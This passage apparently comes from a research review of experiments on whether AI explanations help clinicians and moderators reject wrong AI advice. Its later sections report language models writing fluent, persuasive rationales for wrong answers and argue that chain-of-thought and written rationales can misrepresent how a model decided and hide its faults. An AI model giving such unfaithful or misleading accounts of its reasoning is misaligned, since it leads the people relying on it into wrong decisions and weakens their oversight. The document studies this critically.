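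The researchers had invented the recommendations. For four patients the doses were safe, and for two they were dangerously high or low. Around the recommendation, the screen displayed four explanations at once:

- a sentence on how much better the recommended action was than the alternatives, by the AI's own estimate;
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death;
- the five most important features;
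- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI.

If doctors use explanations to catch bad advice, they should look at them more when the advice looks wrong. Glasses with cameras recorded the doctors' fixations, the points where their eyes rested. Fixations on the AI screen averaged 962 when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommended doses. Fixations on each explanation averaged 94 when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, and the confidence intervals overlap. Nagendran and colleagues warn that the experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably, so the doctors may have looked at the explanations somewhat more when the advice was unsafe.

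The doctors did reject unsafe advice more often than safe advice. Their final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kg per minute, and from the safe ones by 0.04. For fluid, the differences were similar, at 155 and 171 ml per hour. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and a specialist could probably recognise many of them without an explanation. If the mistakes had been less obvious, the doctors might have consulted the explanations more often, or might not have noticed the mistakes at all.

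A more serious limitation is that each patient had the same explanations whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. Doctors could use the explanations to detect an unsafe dose only if they read carefully enough to notice that the reasons did not fit it. The experiment can show where doctors looked when they rejected bad advice, but not whether they would have rejected less of it without explanations, because every recommendation came with them. The researchers describe a better design with six groups, in which safe and unsafe advice each comes with good explanations, poor explanations or none.

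Eye movements are also an imperfect guide to thought. A doctor can take in a short bar chart at a glance but needs longer to read a paragraph about a past patient, even if the paragraph contributes nothing to the decision.

An earlier experiment by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) tested the effect on decisions more directly, using a tool for choosing antidepressants that made some deliberately poor recommendations. According to Nagendran and colleagues, the explanations did not stop clinicians from following them. This agrees with Jabbour's trial, in which heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. Nagendran and colleagues also describe an experiment with people outside medicine in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but good and poor explanations increased that influence equally. The participants may have taken the presence of an explanation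 as a sign that the advice was good. In the accuracy formula, such an explanation raises both R and W.

### British general practitioners and the risk of cancer

A general practitioner (GP) in England who suspects cancer can refer the patient to a specialist, who should see the patient within two weeks. National guidance sets the threshold for referral at a 3% risk of cancer, which means accepting about 33 referrals for every cancer found. At that threshold, a missed cancer counts as roughly 32 times as bad as a needless referral (0.97 divided by 0.03), by the same arithmetic used earlier for sepsis alerts.

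In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) showed 20 written cases of possible bowel cancer to 157 GPs. The GPs estimated the risk of cancer and said how likely they were to refer the patient. They then saw an estimate from QCancer, an algorithm that calculates the risk from a patient's age, habits and symptoms, and could revise both answers. They were not told the algorithm's name.

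A random half of the GPs had first read a short description of the algorithm. It covered the 2.5 million patients whose data were used to build the model, the meaning of its estimates and its accuracy in a separate group of patients, but not why one patient scored higher than another. Reading the description had no detectable effect on referral decisions. But 90% of the GPs who read it said they would probably or definitely trust the algorithm, and at the end of the experiment they rated it somewhat more favourably than the other GPs did.

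After seeing the risk estimate itself, GPs did become more or less inclined to refer in 26% of cases, though they reversed their decision in only 3%. The share of appropriate decisions rose from 63% to 68%. The odds of a change were almost three times as high when GPs had underestimated the risk as when they had overestimated it. Some GPs said that a high score could alarm them but a low one would not lead them to drop a referral they already had in mind.

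That caution may be reasonable, but the experiment can't show whether it is, because the researchers used the algorithm's own score to decide which referrals were appropriate. Referral counted as right if QCancer put the risk above 3% and wrong if it put the risk below 3%. Its advice therefore always counted as correct, and a GP who correctly sensed that the algorithm had missed something would have been marked wrong for disagreeing.

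Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, analysed the risk estimates from the same experiment. The GPs gave about equal weight to the algorithm and to their own judgement, and they did not discount the algorithm much more when it strongly disagreed with them. In older experiments, mostly with students and unimportant tasks, people usually gave advice a weight of only 0.2 to 0.3. The GPs were already willing to take an unexplained number seriously, so an explanation meant to persuade them has less to add.

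In a later study, Pálfi and colleagues did explain individual scores, using charts that showed how much each feature had contributed. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the charts raised neither trust in the algorithm nor use of its advice. One suggested reason was that the GPs found the charts hard to understand.

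Another reason may be that a referral depends on more than the risk. Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of physicians' referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm*, asked 200 other GPs about similar cases and then about their values. The algorithm lowered their willingness to refer by an average of only 0.06 points on a five-point scale. The best predictor of referral was how much a GP thought referrals benefited patients. GPs who considered a missed cancer much worse than a needless referral also referred more. Seeing the algorithm did not significantly weaken the influence of such values.

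Two GPs can therefore agree that a patient's risk is 4% and still decide differently. A chart that perfectly explained the 4% would not settle their disagreement. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues similarly found that a model's predictions made clinicians' estimates of patients' survival more accurate but did not change their key decisions about palliative care referrals or planning for future care. The researchers left explanations of the predictions to future work.

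### Liking an explanation, understanding it and using it

The charts may be hard to understand. Rago and colleagues tested two kinds of feature attribution, SHAP and Occlusion-1, on 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, using QCancer's estimates of the risk of gullet or stomach cancer. Occlusion-1 replaces one feature at a time with the value for a healthy 40-year-old and reports how much the estimated risk falls.

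One fictional patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, little appetite and trouble swallowing. QCancer put her risk at 31.9%. Occlusion-1 gave these results:

| Feature | Change in risk due to the feature (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | +30.8 |
| Age 65 | +28.7 |
| Indigestion | +22.1 |
| Heavy smoking | +17.7 |
| Loss of appetite | +11.3 |
| Body mass index of 30.6 | −2.2 |

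Each number is how much her risk would fall if that one feature were removed and nothing else changed. If she could swallow normally, for example, her risk would be 31.9 − 30.8 = 1.1%. The numbers add up to 108 points, more than three times her total risk, because the features strengthen one another and removing any one of them removes much of the combined effect. SHAP's shares would add up, but they don't show how much her risk would fall if only one feature were removed.

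The participants chose among four descriptions of what such a percentage meant. A typical medical student had about a 24% chance of choosing correctly for SHAP, no better than guessing, and about 39% for Occlusion-1. The difference between the methods could be due to chance, and the wording of the four descriptions may have made the task too hard. Still, 86% of the students correctly named the top feature in at least three of their four cases, and the students rated their own understanding of SHAP at 6.2 out of 10. So a user can feel fairly comfortable with a chart and identify its top feature without knowing what the percentages mean.

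Working clinicians' opinions of explanations are an equally poor guide to what the explanations do for them. In the 2023 experiment on doses, Nagendran and colleagues asked the doctors to rate the explanations' usefulness from 1 to 5. The average was about 2, and the ratings were unrelated to how closely the doctors followed advice that came with an explanation. In the 2024 simulation, the ratings were much more favourable, averaging 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but they were unrelated to how often the doctors had looked at each explanation.

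Explanations sometimes don't change even health professionals' opinions of a model. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki and colleagues asked health professionals about a model that predicted risk for patients with COVID-19. Adding an explanation produced no significant change in their satisfaction, their trust or their sense of understanding how the model reached its recommendation. Most had already responded positively to the model's output alone. Less expert professionals found the tool more helpful, even without an explanation. Those who most wanted to know the contributing features found the unexplained output least helpful for making safe decisions. Explanations may therefore matter to a particular group of users even when the average response doesn't change, but these self-reports don't show that those users would make better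 decisions with an explanation.

In 2022, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues studied how a decision-support system's advice affected healthcare providers' judgement with and without an explanation. According to Rago and colleagues, the providers preferred advice that came with an explanation but were not very satisfied with the explanations themselves. Later papers also cite the experiment as a warning that explanations can make errors harder to detect by encouraging people to defer to the system.

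Clinicians' opinions of a display still matter, because a doctor who finds it irritating may switch it off. But clinicians can rate a display highly whether it improves their decisions, worsens them or has no effect.

### Recent studies with working tools

Two recent studies gave clinicians a more finished product and let them use it for longer. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professionals searched overnight recordings for arousals, the brief disturbances of sleep that help doctors diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. Each worked through about twelve hours of recordings, partly alone and partly with an AI that proposed where arousals began. They could accept, adjust or ignore each proposal.

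The opaque version of the AI only proposed events, while the transparent version also displayed the model's confidence over time, the threshold for proposing an event, the most likely moment of onset, and charts of the signals that had influenced the model. The professionals either used the AI from the start or used it to check their own scoring after they had finished.

When professionals used the system to check their work after scoring, the transparent version improved event-by-event performance by a median of about 30% over the opaque version. This is one of the more encouraging results for explanations in medicine, and it fits the theory that people must do some checking to benefit. A professional who has already scored the night has an independent opinion to compare with each proposal. However, having help from the start was faster, and most participants preferred it. Seven of the eight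 said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

The confidence display, rather than the feature attributions, may have produced most of the improvement, since an uncertain proposal is an obvious one to inspect. A sceptic might also have doubted the attributions, because across the test recordings the model relied most on the pulse and on belts that measure breathing, although the scoring rules require an arousal to be visible in the brain's electrical activity. The researchers also chose a method that might introduce artefacts into some of the charts, and treated any unfaithful explanation as a chance to see whether participants would notice.

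A further reason for caution is that correctness was judged mainly against the clinical scoring standard used to train the AI. Professionals from other clinics may score differently without being wrong, and agreeing more with the AI would also bring them closer to that standard. The researchers therefore repeated comparisons against a consensus of the participants' own scores as a secondary check.

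In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a system called AICare with 16 clinicians. Kidney specialists used it to assess patients with end-stage kidney disease, and obstetricians to assess the risk of premature birth. AICare plots a patient's risk from visit to visit, ranks the features behind it, compares the patient with others and adds a recommendation written by a language model. A clinician can select a feature to see how it has changed over time.

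With AICare, the clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence in their diagnoses, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Reducing effort is useful in a busy clinic. The added confidence is a doubtful benefit, because a clinician who feels surer of a wrong diagnosis is less likely to ask for a second opinion. The dermatologists in the melanoma study also became more confident without becoming more accurate.

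Senior and junior clinicians also used the tool differently. Seniors opened more of the underlying data, challenged the AI's logic, and tended to take slightly longer. Juniors clicked less and used the display to organise their own analysis. Zhu and colleagues call the seniors' behaviour "adversarial verification", which is what explanations are supposed to encourage. But the study had 16 participants and found no overall gain in accuracy, so it doesn't establish that this checking caught mistakes.

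### What an experiment needs to detect better rejection

To test whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice, an experiment has to include some advice that is wrong by a standard other than the model's own output, compare explained advice with the same advice unexplained, and report clinicians' responses to the wrong advice separately. Few of these experiments meet all three conditions.

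| Experiment | Same advice without explanation? | Wrong advice by an independent standard? | Could it detect better rejection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood products | Yes | Correctness was not an outcome | No, it measured acceptance |
| Nagendran and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | No, the best dose is unknown | No |
| Nagendran and colleagues, 2024 | No | Yes, extreme doses | No, only where doctors looked |
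| Jacobs and colleagues | Yes | Yes, deliberately poor advice | Yes, and explanations did not help |
| Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2022 | Yes, without the general description | No, the algorithm set the standard | No |
| COVID-19 risk | Yes | Not part of the attitude comparison | No, it compared attitudes |
| Kraft and colleagues | Yes, the opaque version | Partly, through a secondary consensus standard | In part, because its score counts wrongly accepted events along with missed ones |
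| Zhu and colleagues | It tested the features as a package | Errors counted, but for diagnoses overall | No, only a change in overall accuracy |

Experiments also need enough cases with wrong advice, because only those cases show whether clinicians reject it. The 19 doctors in the simulation each faced two unsafe recommendations, for a total of 38 decisions. If half of those recommendations had come without explanations, the explanations would have had to cut the rate of following unsafe advice by about 40 percentage points, for example from 70% to 30%, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. This is a rough calculation that treats every decision as independent. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40%, which would still matter a great deal on a ward, would take nearly 400 decisions on wrong advice in each group.

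## Experiments with content moderators and people standing in for them

Most of the people who acted as moderators in this research were crowdworkers, members of the public paid to do short online tasks. The eight experiments, published between 2020 and 2025, included about 4,400 crowdworkers, 27 journalists and only 25 professional moderators.

Crowdworkers have usually read a definition of hate speech a few minutes earlier, so they may learn from an explanation what a moderator already knows. The right answer is also less certain than in a study of chest X-rays. Depending on the experiment, it is the majority view of other crowdworkers, the label in a public dataset or the researchers' own judgement.

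### Twenty-five Snapchat moderators

For *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese and colleagues ran an experiment at Snapchat with professional moderators, none of whom were new hires. Each moderator judged whether 2,400 short English posts broke the platform's rules, with 800 posts in each of three displays. The first showed only the post, the second added the text of the rule that the post supposedly broke, and the third tagged the relevant words in the post. For "immigrants are parasites", the rule would mention dehumanising comparisons with insects, while the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as the dehumanising comparison. The researchers varied the order of the displays and rotated the posts among the displays.

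Showing the rule barely changed the average time per post (by 0.02 seconds). Experienced moderators have little to learn from rereading their own policy, and 20 of the 25 said they looked at it only when in doubt. The tags cut the average time of 18.14 seconds by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%. Fifteen moderators said they used the tags consistently, and 21 (84%) preferred them to the other displays.

With only the post to read, moderators' average times ranged from 6.6 to 45 seconds. With tags, nine moderators became clearly faster, three became slower and 13 did not clearly change. All three who slowed down had seen the tags first. About half of the group said the posts differed from their usual ones, so these three may have been slower with tags because they were still getting used to the material. Getting used to the material can't explain the average time saved with tags, because each display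 came first about equally often.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,000 moderators could prevent a large share of engagement with hate speech in German if they started with the tweets that software ranks as most hateful and most popular. Arabic would need at least ten times as many moderators. Saving 1.34 seconds per post would let 1,000 moderators do the work of about 1,080, which would help a large platform but do little to meet the need in Arabic.

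Neither kind of explanation clearly changed accuracy, even on posts with misleading explanations. One post in ten broke no rule but had an explanation that presented it as a violation. Calabrese and colleagues made these explanations by inventing a tag or deleting one that marked the writer's disagreement. In "Women like me are scum? Shut up", the last two words show that the writer rejects the insult. Without a tag on them, the display presents the post as an attack on women. Another one in ten was hateful but had the wrong explanation. In one of these, the writer called Muslim countries "full of terrorists", but the tags marked the writer's boyfriend as the target.

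The 25 moderators judged 80 of the harmless posts in each display, or 2,000 decisions per display. By a rough calculation that treats every decision as independent, that is enough to detect a change in accuracy of about four percentage points. So the tags probably didn't make professionals much more or less likely to accept wrong flags.

People wrote all the correct explanations, because the best software for producing such tags scored only 53% on a standard measure of accuracy. The researchers wanted to know whether good explanations help, and they couldn't have learned that from software that inaccurate. The 7.4% is therefore an estimate for nearly ideal tags. Tags with more mistakes might save less time, or even slow moderators down if they learned to double-check them. Some moderators complained about errors even in this experiment.

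The moderators also said they still had to read the whole post for context. When they are unsure in their normal work, it is usually because of slang, unfamiliar symbols or a lack of cultural background. Tags on words in the post don't explain the slang or symbols, or provide the missing background. The results fit the earlier prediction that explanations would do little to reduce over-reliance on the AI when posts take only seconds to read.

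### Highlighting the words behind the score

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested whether feature attribution helps people catch a model's errors. They showed 480 crowdworkers comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and asked whether up to a quarter, up to half, up to three quarters, or more of people would call each one toxic. Another 108 crowdworkers had rated the comments beforehand to establish the answers.

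The researchers chose many comments that the model got wrong, so that highlights couldn't raise accuracy just by persuading people to follow the model. It put only 37.5% of the comments in the correct band.

| Display | Correct band | Agreed with the model | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
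| Highlights only | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Seeing the prediction made people more likely to agree with the model, whether it was right or wrong. Adding highlights changed neither their agreement with it nor their accuracy. The study had enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so a large benefit is unlikely.

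When people saw highlights without a prediction, they missed more toxic comments but wrongly judged fewer harmless ones to be toxic. Carton and colleagues suggest that people focused on the highlighted words and paid less attention to the rest, which sometimes contained the abuse. When people also saw the prediction, the highlights shifted mistakes in the same direction, but the shift was small enough that it could be due to chance.

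The highlights showed exactly which words the prediction rested on, because one part of the model selected words and another made the prediction from those words alone. Unfaithful highlights therefore can't explain the disappointing result. Highlights from a simple list of toxic words, which did not always match the model's reasoning, produced about the same accuracy (51.8%). The researchers think people could already find the rude words, and that the hard part was predicting how others would take them.

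In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) used a similar model but had 240 crowdworkers write rules for when the software could act by itself, such as "if a comment contains this word and the model calls it toxic, report it". Before adopting a rule, they could search for a word and see how the model had labelled the comments that contained it. One group saw only the labels, a second also saw the highlighted words, and a third saw the highlights and a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often. A fourth group wrote ordinary word filters without a model.

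When people delegated in this way, comments reported under their rules were more likely to be toxic than those the model reported by itself. This was true for Wikipedia comments, which the model had been trained on, and for Reddit comments, which were new to it. The explanations helped people finish sooner but did not improve their rules. On Reddit, the full set of rules from people who saw the list was less precise than the set from people who saw only the labels.

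The list may have steered them towards a common swear word. On Wikipedia that word is a good sign of an attack, but Reddit users also swear when they are being friendly. So the list accurately showed what the model relied on, but was a poor guide to when people should rely on the model. Lai and colleagues also tried a version of their model on a real Reddit forum, where the moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless comments.

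### Spelling out what is wrong with a post

Hateful posts often imply their message, and highlighting rude words doesn't help when a post contains none. The experiments with the largest gains in accuracy used explanations that state what the post implies or name the kind of abuse.

In *BiasX* (2023), 454 crowdworkers judged 30 posts. Ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless, such as an angry, swearing-filled complaint about the weather. Participants chose among four actions, from allowing the post to blocking it. Some had no explanation, and some saw only the name of the group the post supposedly targeted. Others read a sentence explaining what stereotype the post implied or why it was harmless. Experts wrote these sentences for some of these participants, and the language model GPT-3.5 wrote them for the others.

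The experts' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts, by 7.7 on the deceptively harmless ones and by 4.7 overall. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by only 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts, mainly because GPT-3.5 explained only six of those ten posts correctly, while the experts explained all ten correctly.

Results for two posts illustrate why an explanation needs to be correct. One post contained a stereotype about transgender people that 60.3% of participants missed without an explanation. GPT-3.5's correct explanation raised accuracy on that post by 20.5 percentage points, slightly more than the experts' explanation did. GPT-3.5 described another toxic post as harmless, and only 39.8% of participants who read that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation.

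The result for expert-written explanations, like that of Gaube and colleagues, shows that people follow good explanations, but not that they can reject bad ones. The researchers also chose the posts, decided the right answers and wrote the expert explanations, so anyone who believed an explanation would agree with the answer key. The condition that named only the target group is a partial check on this, because it hinted at the verdict without giving a reason. It did not improve accuracy, but GPT-3.5 supplied the names and got some wrong, so the comparison with the expert explanations isn't fair.

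*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger gain with tags much like those at Snapchat. Intent tags mark a phrase as a threat, an insult, incitement to a crime, a hostile comparison or general animosity. Group tags mark mentions of characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. The paper's ethics statement calls the 100 participants professional moderators, but the researchers recruited them through Clickworker, a crowdwork site. Each participant judged about 63 posts.

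| Display | Accuracy | Seconds per post |
|---|---|---|
| Post only | 67% | 27.0 |
| Model's probability of hate speech | 71% | 31.8 |
| Random probability | 67% | 33.7 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.1 |
| Group tags on random words | 64% | 39.5 |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 |
| Intent tags on random words | 66% | 38.3 |

This is one of the more informative experiments on moderation because it included random tags. Unlike the random highlights on fake hotel reviews, random intent tags helped people no more than having no tags, so the benefit came from the content of the real tags. People with real tags also did better than the model, which classified 70% of the posts correctly, so they can't just have copied its answers.

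Intent tags beat the model's probability, the nearest equivalent to a flag alone, by eight points. Participants evidently had little idea which probabilities to believe, since their average rating of how certain the model seemed was almost the same for its real probabilities as for random ones (3.08 and 3.12 out of 5).

Results may be weaker on a real platform. Before the experiment, five senior moderators reviewed the tagged posts, and Carvallo and colleagues used only those on which at least four agreed. This would have removed many borderline posts and perhaps some bad tags.

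### Convincing reasons for the wrong answer

A language model can also generate fluent arguments for a false conclusion. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 to explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful, and then why the same tweet was not. They chose the tweets so that earlier raters had disagreed about half of them. The researchers then had 2,400 crowdworkers rate how hateful the tweets were. Some saw no explanation, and others first read one or both of GPT-3's explanations, or some background on the tweet.

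One tweet said, in effect, that Twitter should ban the Nazis before worrying about the writer's own tweets. When prompted to explain why the tweet was hateful, GPT-3 generated an explanation that the tweet played down the seriousness of Nazi ideology. This is a bad reading of the tweet, but it is confidently worded and sounds like a moral concern.

According to Wang and colleagues, the explanations could lead people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. The study's persuasiveness ratings suggest that it is easier to talk people into seeing hate in a harmless tweet than into overlooking it in a hateful one, which on a platform would mean more wrong removals. For hateful tweets, GPT-3's simplest arguments scored 3.6 out of 5 when they correctly called the tweet hateful and 2.3 when they defended it. For harmless tweets, the false accusations scored 3.4 and the correct defences 3.0.

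This was a severe test because GPT-3 was instructed to argue for a given side. A moderation system would argue only for its own conclusion, which would usually be right if the system was good. The 20% also includes some disagreement that GPT-3 did not cause. Different people rated the tweets with and without explanations, and Calabrese and colleagues point out that non-professionals often change their minds about a post over time. The result is still a warning about written rationales, because the qualities that made people like GPT-3's explanations, such as fluency, don't depend on whether the conclusion is true. Wang and colleagues observed that showing the arguments for both sides together might reduce the risk.

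Expertise seems to offer some protection. In Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists judged whether eight news items were true. The task differs from moderating hate speech, but participants also had to decide whether to believe a flag on someone else's words. A simulated AI rated six items correctly and two wrongly. One version gave only its rating, another added highlights and a note on the article's readability, and a third added a written explanation. People prepared all the highlights and written explanations.

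With the AI's help, the crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%. The journalists' accuracy rose from 88% to 89%, which could be due to chance. With written explanations, the crowdworkers were nearly as accurate as the journalists, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant. This is weak evidence that the groups were equally accurate, because only ten journalists used the version with written explanations.

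Both kinds of explanation raised the crowdworkers' trust in the AI. On the two items that the AI got wrong, the crowdworkers also followed it more than the journalists did. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations, their most successful format, also encouraged blind trust, especially among crowdworkers. Two wrong items are too few to reliably estimate how often this would happen.

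Moderators probably resemble the journalists more than the crowdworkers, so the benefits and dangers may be smaller for a platform's own staff than in the crowdwork experiments. The Snapchat moderators fit that pattern, since their accuracy stayed about the same whether the tags were right or wrong.

### Speed against accuracy

In the experiments that measured both time and accuracy, some displays saved time, but the only ones that made people more accurate took extra time.

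| What the display added | Who used it | Change in time per post | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the rule | Snapchat moderators | None | None clear |
| Tags for the target and the abuse | Snapchat moderators | −1.3 seconds | None clear |
| Highlighted words, compared with the prediction alone | Crowdworkers (Carton and colleagues) | −1.9 seconds | None clear |
| Expert explanations | Crowdworkers (*BiasX*) | +4 to 5 seconds | +4.7 points |
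| Intent tags | Crowdworkers (Carvallo and colleagues) | +6.3 seconds | +12 points |
| Intent tags on random words | Crowdworkers (Carvallo and colleagues) | +11.2 seconds | −1 point |

The last row shows that slowing people down isn't enough to make them more accurate. In *BiasX*, naming only the target group added about four seconds without improving accuracy. Participants probably spent those seconds trying to work out what the label meant, since one or two words take almost no time to read. More participants found the task mentally demanding with this label (56%) than with a full explanation (41%).

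Similar tags made the Snapchat moderators faster but Carvallo's crowdworkers slower. Professionals already know what counts as a dehumanising comparison, so with a tag they can go straight to the phrase they would have looked for. A crowdworker may have to stop to consider whether the phrase really is one. That extra thought could explain why the crowdworkers became more accurate, and moderators who already do this thinking would have less to gain. No experiment has tested this by giving both groups the same posts and tags.

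Whether the extra seconds are worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does. At the speeds in Carvallo's table, a person without tags would review about 133 posts an hour and get 89 right and 44 wrong. With intent tags, the same person would review 108 and get 85 right and 23 wrong, which cuts wrong decisions by almost half with little change in the number of right ones. But 25 more posts would stay in the queue each hour, and some of them would be abusive.

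*BiasX* suggests a compromise: showing explanations only for difficult posts. Most of the Snapchat moderators did something similar on their own, consulting the rule only when in doubt. But the software would have to recognise which posts are difficult, and classifiers often misjudge the subtle ones that people most need help with.

### The emotional cost to moderators

Reading abuse all day can harm moderators' mental health, and an explanation might reduce or increase that harm. Highlights could let a moderator decide without reading every insult, but other displays add hateful text to read.

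Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, asked 283 crowdworkers, some of whom identified as Asian, to judge 12 tweets that a model had flagged as anti-Asian hate during the Covid-19 pandemic. Only six were hateful. One group saw just the tweets, and another saw highlights of the words that had most influenced the model. A third group saw counterfactuals, which are edited versions of the tweets that the model would no longer flag.

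Before and after the task, participants rated six negative feelings, such as sadness and fear, from 1 to 5. The total rose by an average of 3.4 points among those who saw only the tweets and by 1.7 points among those who also saw highlights. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlights let people look at a few words without taking in the meaning of the whole tweet. If so, skipping the context may reduce distress, but it may also lead people to miss abuse, as happened in the experiment by Carton and colleagues. Moderators at Snapchat said they needed the context.

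With counterfactuals, negative feelings rose by 4.1 points among Asian participants and by 1.7 among the others. Asian participants were also faster, taking 257 seconds for the 12 tweets rather than 349. The researchers point out that a platform that wanted to save money would therefore have a reason to give hateful posts to moderators from the group under attack, who would work faster but suffer more.

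People who saw counterfactuals also moved slightly further towards agreeing with negative statements about China and South Korea than people who saw only the tweets. One possible reason is that a counterfactual can present an insult as acceptable. For example, one tweet insulted Chinese people and ended with the hashtag "#ChineseVirus". Deleting the hashtag was enough to change the model's verdict, even though the insult remained.

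All these effects are small, and several are only barely statistically significant. The researchers compared many outcomes across displays and groups, which makes it more likely that some differences arose by chance. Their findings on accuracy are of little use. Participants scored below the 50% that random guessing would average, and the average scores reported for the two kinds of explanation are too close together to produce the effect size that the paper gives. The experiment was also very short. Its 12 posts would take less than four minutes at the Snapchat moderators' pace.

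Moderators' own reports may not show whether a display protects them. *HateBuffer* (2025) tried modifying the hateful text itself to make it easier to read, and found that the benefits people perceived differed from the actual effect on their well-being. Many clinicians likewise gave explanations good ratings that had little to do with how they used the explanations.

### Whether the helpful tags explained the model or the post

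The tags that helped the Snapchat moderators came from human annotators. No classifier had flagged the posts, so the tags did not explain a model's decision. The same is true of the expert explanations in *BiasX* and the written explanations in the disinformation experiment. Some of the explanations in the disinformation experiment also included facts that readers could not have found in the article.

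Carvallo's intent tags are a less clear case. Software produced the tags, and the classifier read each post with them already inserted, so they were part of its input. But they did not show how much weight the classifier gave to any tag. A tag labelling a phrase as a "threat" describes the phrase, and a reader can check that description without knowing anything about the classifier.

The displays that did explain a model helped less. The highlights in the experiments by Carton and Lai accurately showed what the model used, but they improved neither individual judgements nor rules. The counterfactual without the hashtag also correctly showed what would change the model's output, and this gave people a false idea of what is wrong with the tweet.

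These experiments don't show that explaining the post is always better, because the explanations of posts were mostly correct and mostly written by people, while Carton's highlights came with a model that was usually wrong. Nobody has compared the two kinds of explanation on the same posts with equally accurate flags. An explanation of the post is in effect a second opinion, and when that opinion is wrong, as GPT-3.5's was on four of the ten subtly toxic posts, it can leave people worse off than no explanation. Such an explanation also can't show, as good highlights might, that a classifier flagged a harmless post just because it named a group.

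In the refugee's complaint about being called a rat, good tags would mark the insult as someone else's words. Bad tags would leave this out and make the complaint look like an attack. They would resemble the faulty explanations that Calabrese and colleagues made by deleting the writer's disagreement. Professional moderators did about as well with those explanations as with none, but they could see the whole post and took the time to read it.

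## Experiments with written rationales and other ways to prompt checking

Experts wrote the most helpful explanations in *BiasX*, but few platforms could pay an expert to explain every flag. A language model can write an explanation in seconds, whether the flag is on a post or a patient. It can also write an equally fluent explanation for the opposite verdict, so the value of its explanations depends largely on whether readers notice bad reasons.

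### How a rationale differs from an attribution

SHAP calculates its bars from the model's outputs. If a sepsis model relies on something unhelpful, such as the doctor's own order for antibiotics, the bars can show this, even if it looks odd. A language model writes a rationale word by word, as it does any other text. The rationale is easier to read than a bar chart and can draw on knowledge that isn't in the patient's record, such as the fact that steroids raise the white cell count, but it can also get such facts wrong.

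The text need not report what produced the answer, either. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, define a language model's explanation as the supporting detail for why an answer is correct, "not necessarily why the model output the answer that it did". Their preparations for an experiment show how loose the connection can be. They asked ChatGPT why the correct answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It produced a paragraph every time, and nine of the 12 paragraphs defending a wrong answer did not contradict themselves.

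Sometimes a second model writes the rationale. For example, a hospital could have a language model turn the SHAP chart for an alert into a written narrative, though the narrative can be no more faithful to the alert model's reasoning than the chart is. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Martens and colleagues in which members of the public found such narratives more convincing than the charts alone in 93% of cases. The narratives also improved people's understanding of the model's reasoning, but they did not affect whether people agreed with the model.

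Many newer models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that these steps may misrepresent the process behind the answer, even though they feed into it, and that users often see only a summary of them, which a smaller model may have written. They also worry that text such as "first I identify the variables, then I infer the conclusion" makes the software look like a colleague who has thought the matter through, and that people leave hard decisions to colleagues who seem competent. Using medicine as their example, they would discourage asking models for user-facing reasons at all. Their paper presents an argument and reports no experiment of its own.

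How much an unfaithful rationale matters depends on how the reader uses it. A moderator can check a post against the rule on dehumanising speech without knowing why the classifier flagged it. But an unfaithful rationale can mislead a moderator who uses it to judge whether the classifier has made a mistake. Suppose the classifier flagged "A Muslim family moved in next door" because of the word "Muslim". A good attribution would highlight that word. A language model asked to justify the flag might instead say that "moved in next door" sounds slightly threatening, which would hide the fault. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, similarly warns that a readable and persuasive explanation can hide a model's failures if it does not match how the model decided.

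### Persuasive wording and wrong predictions

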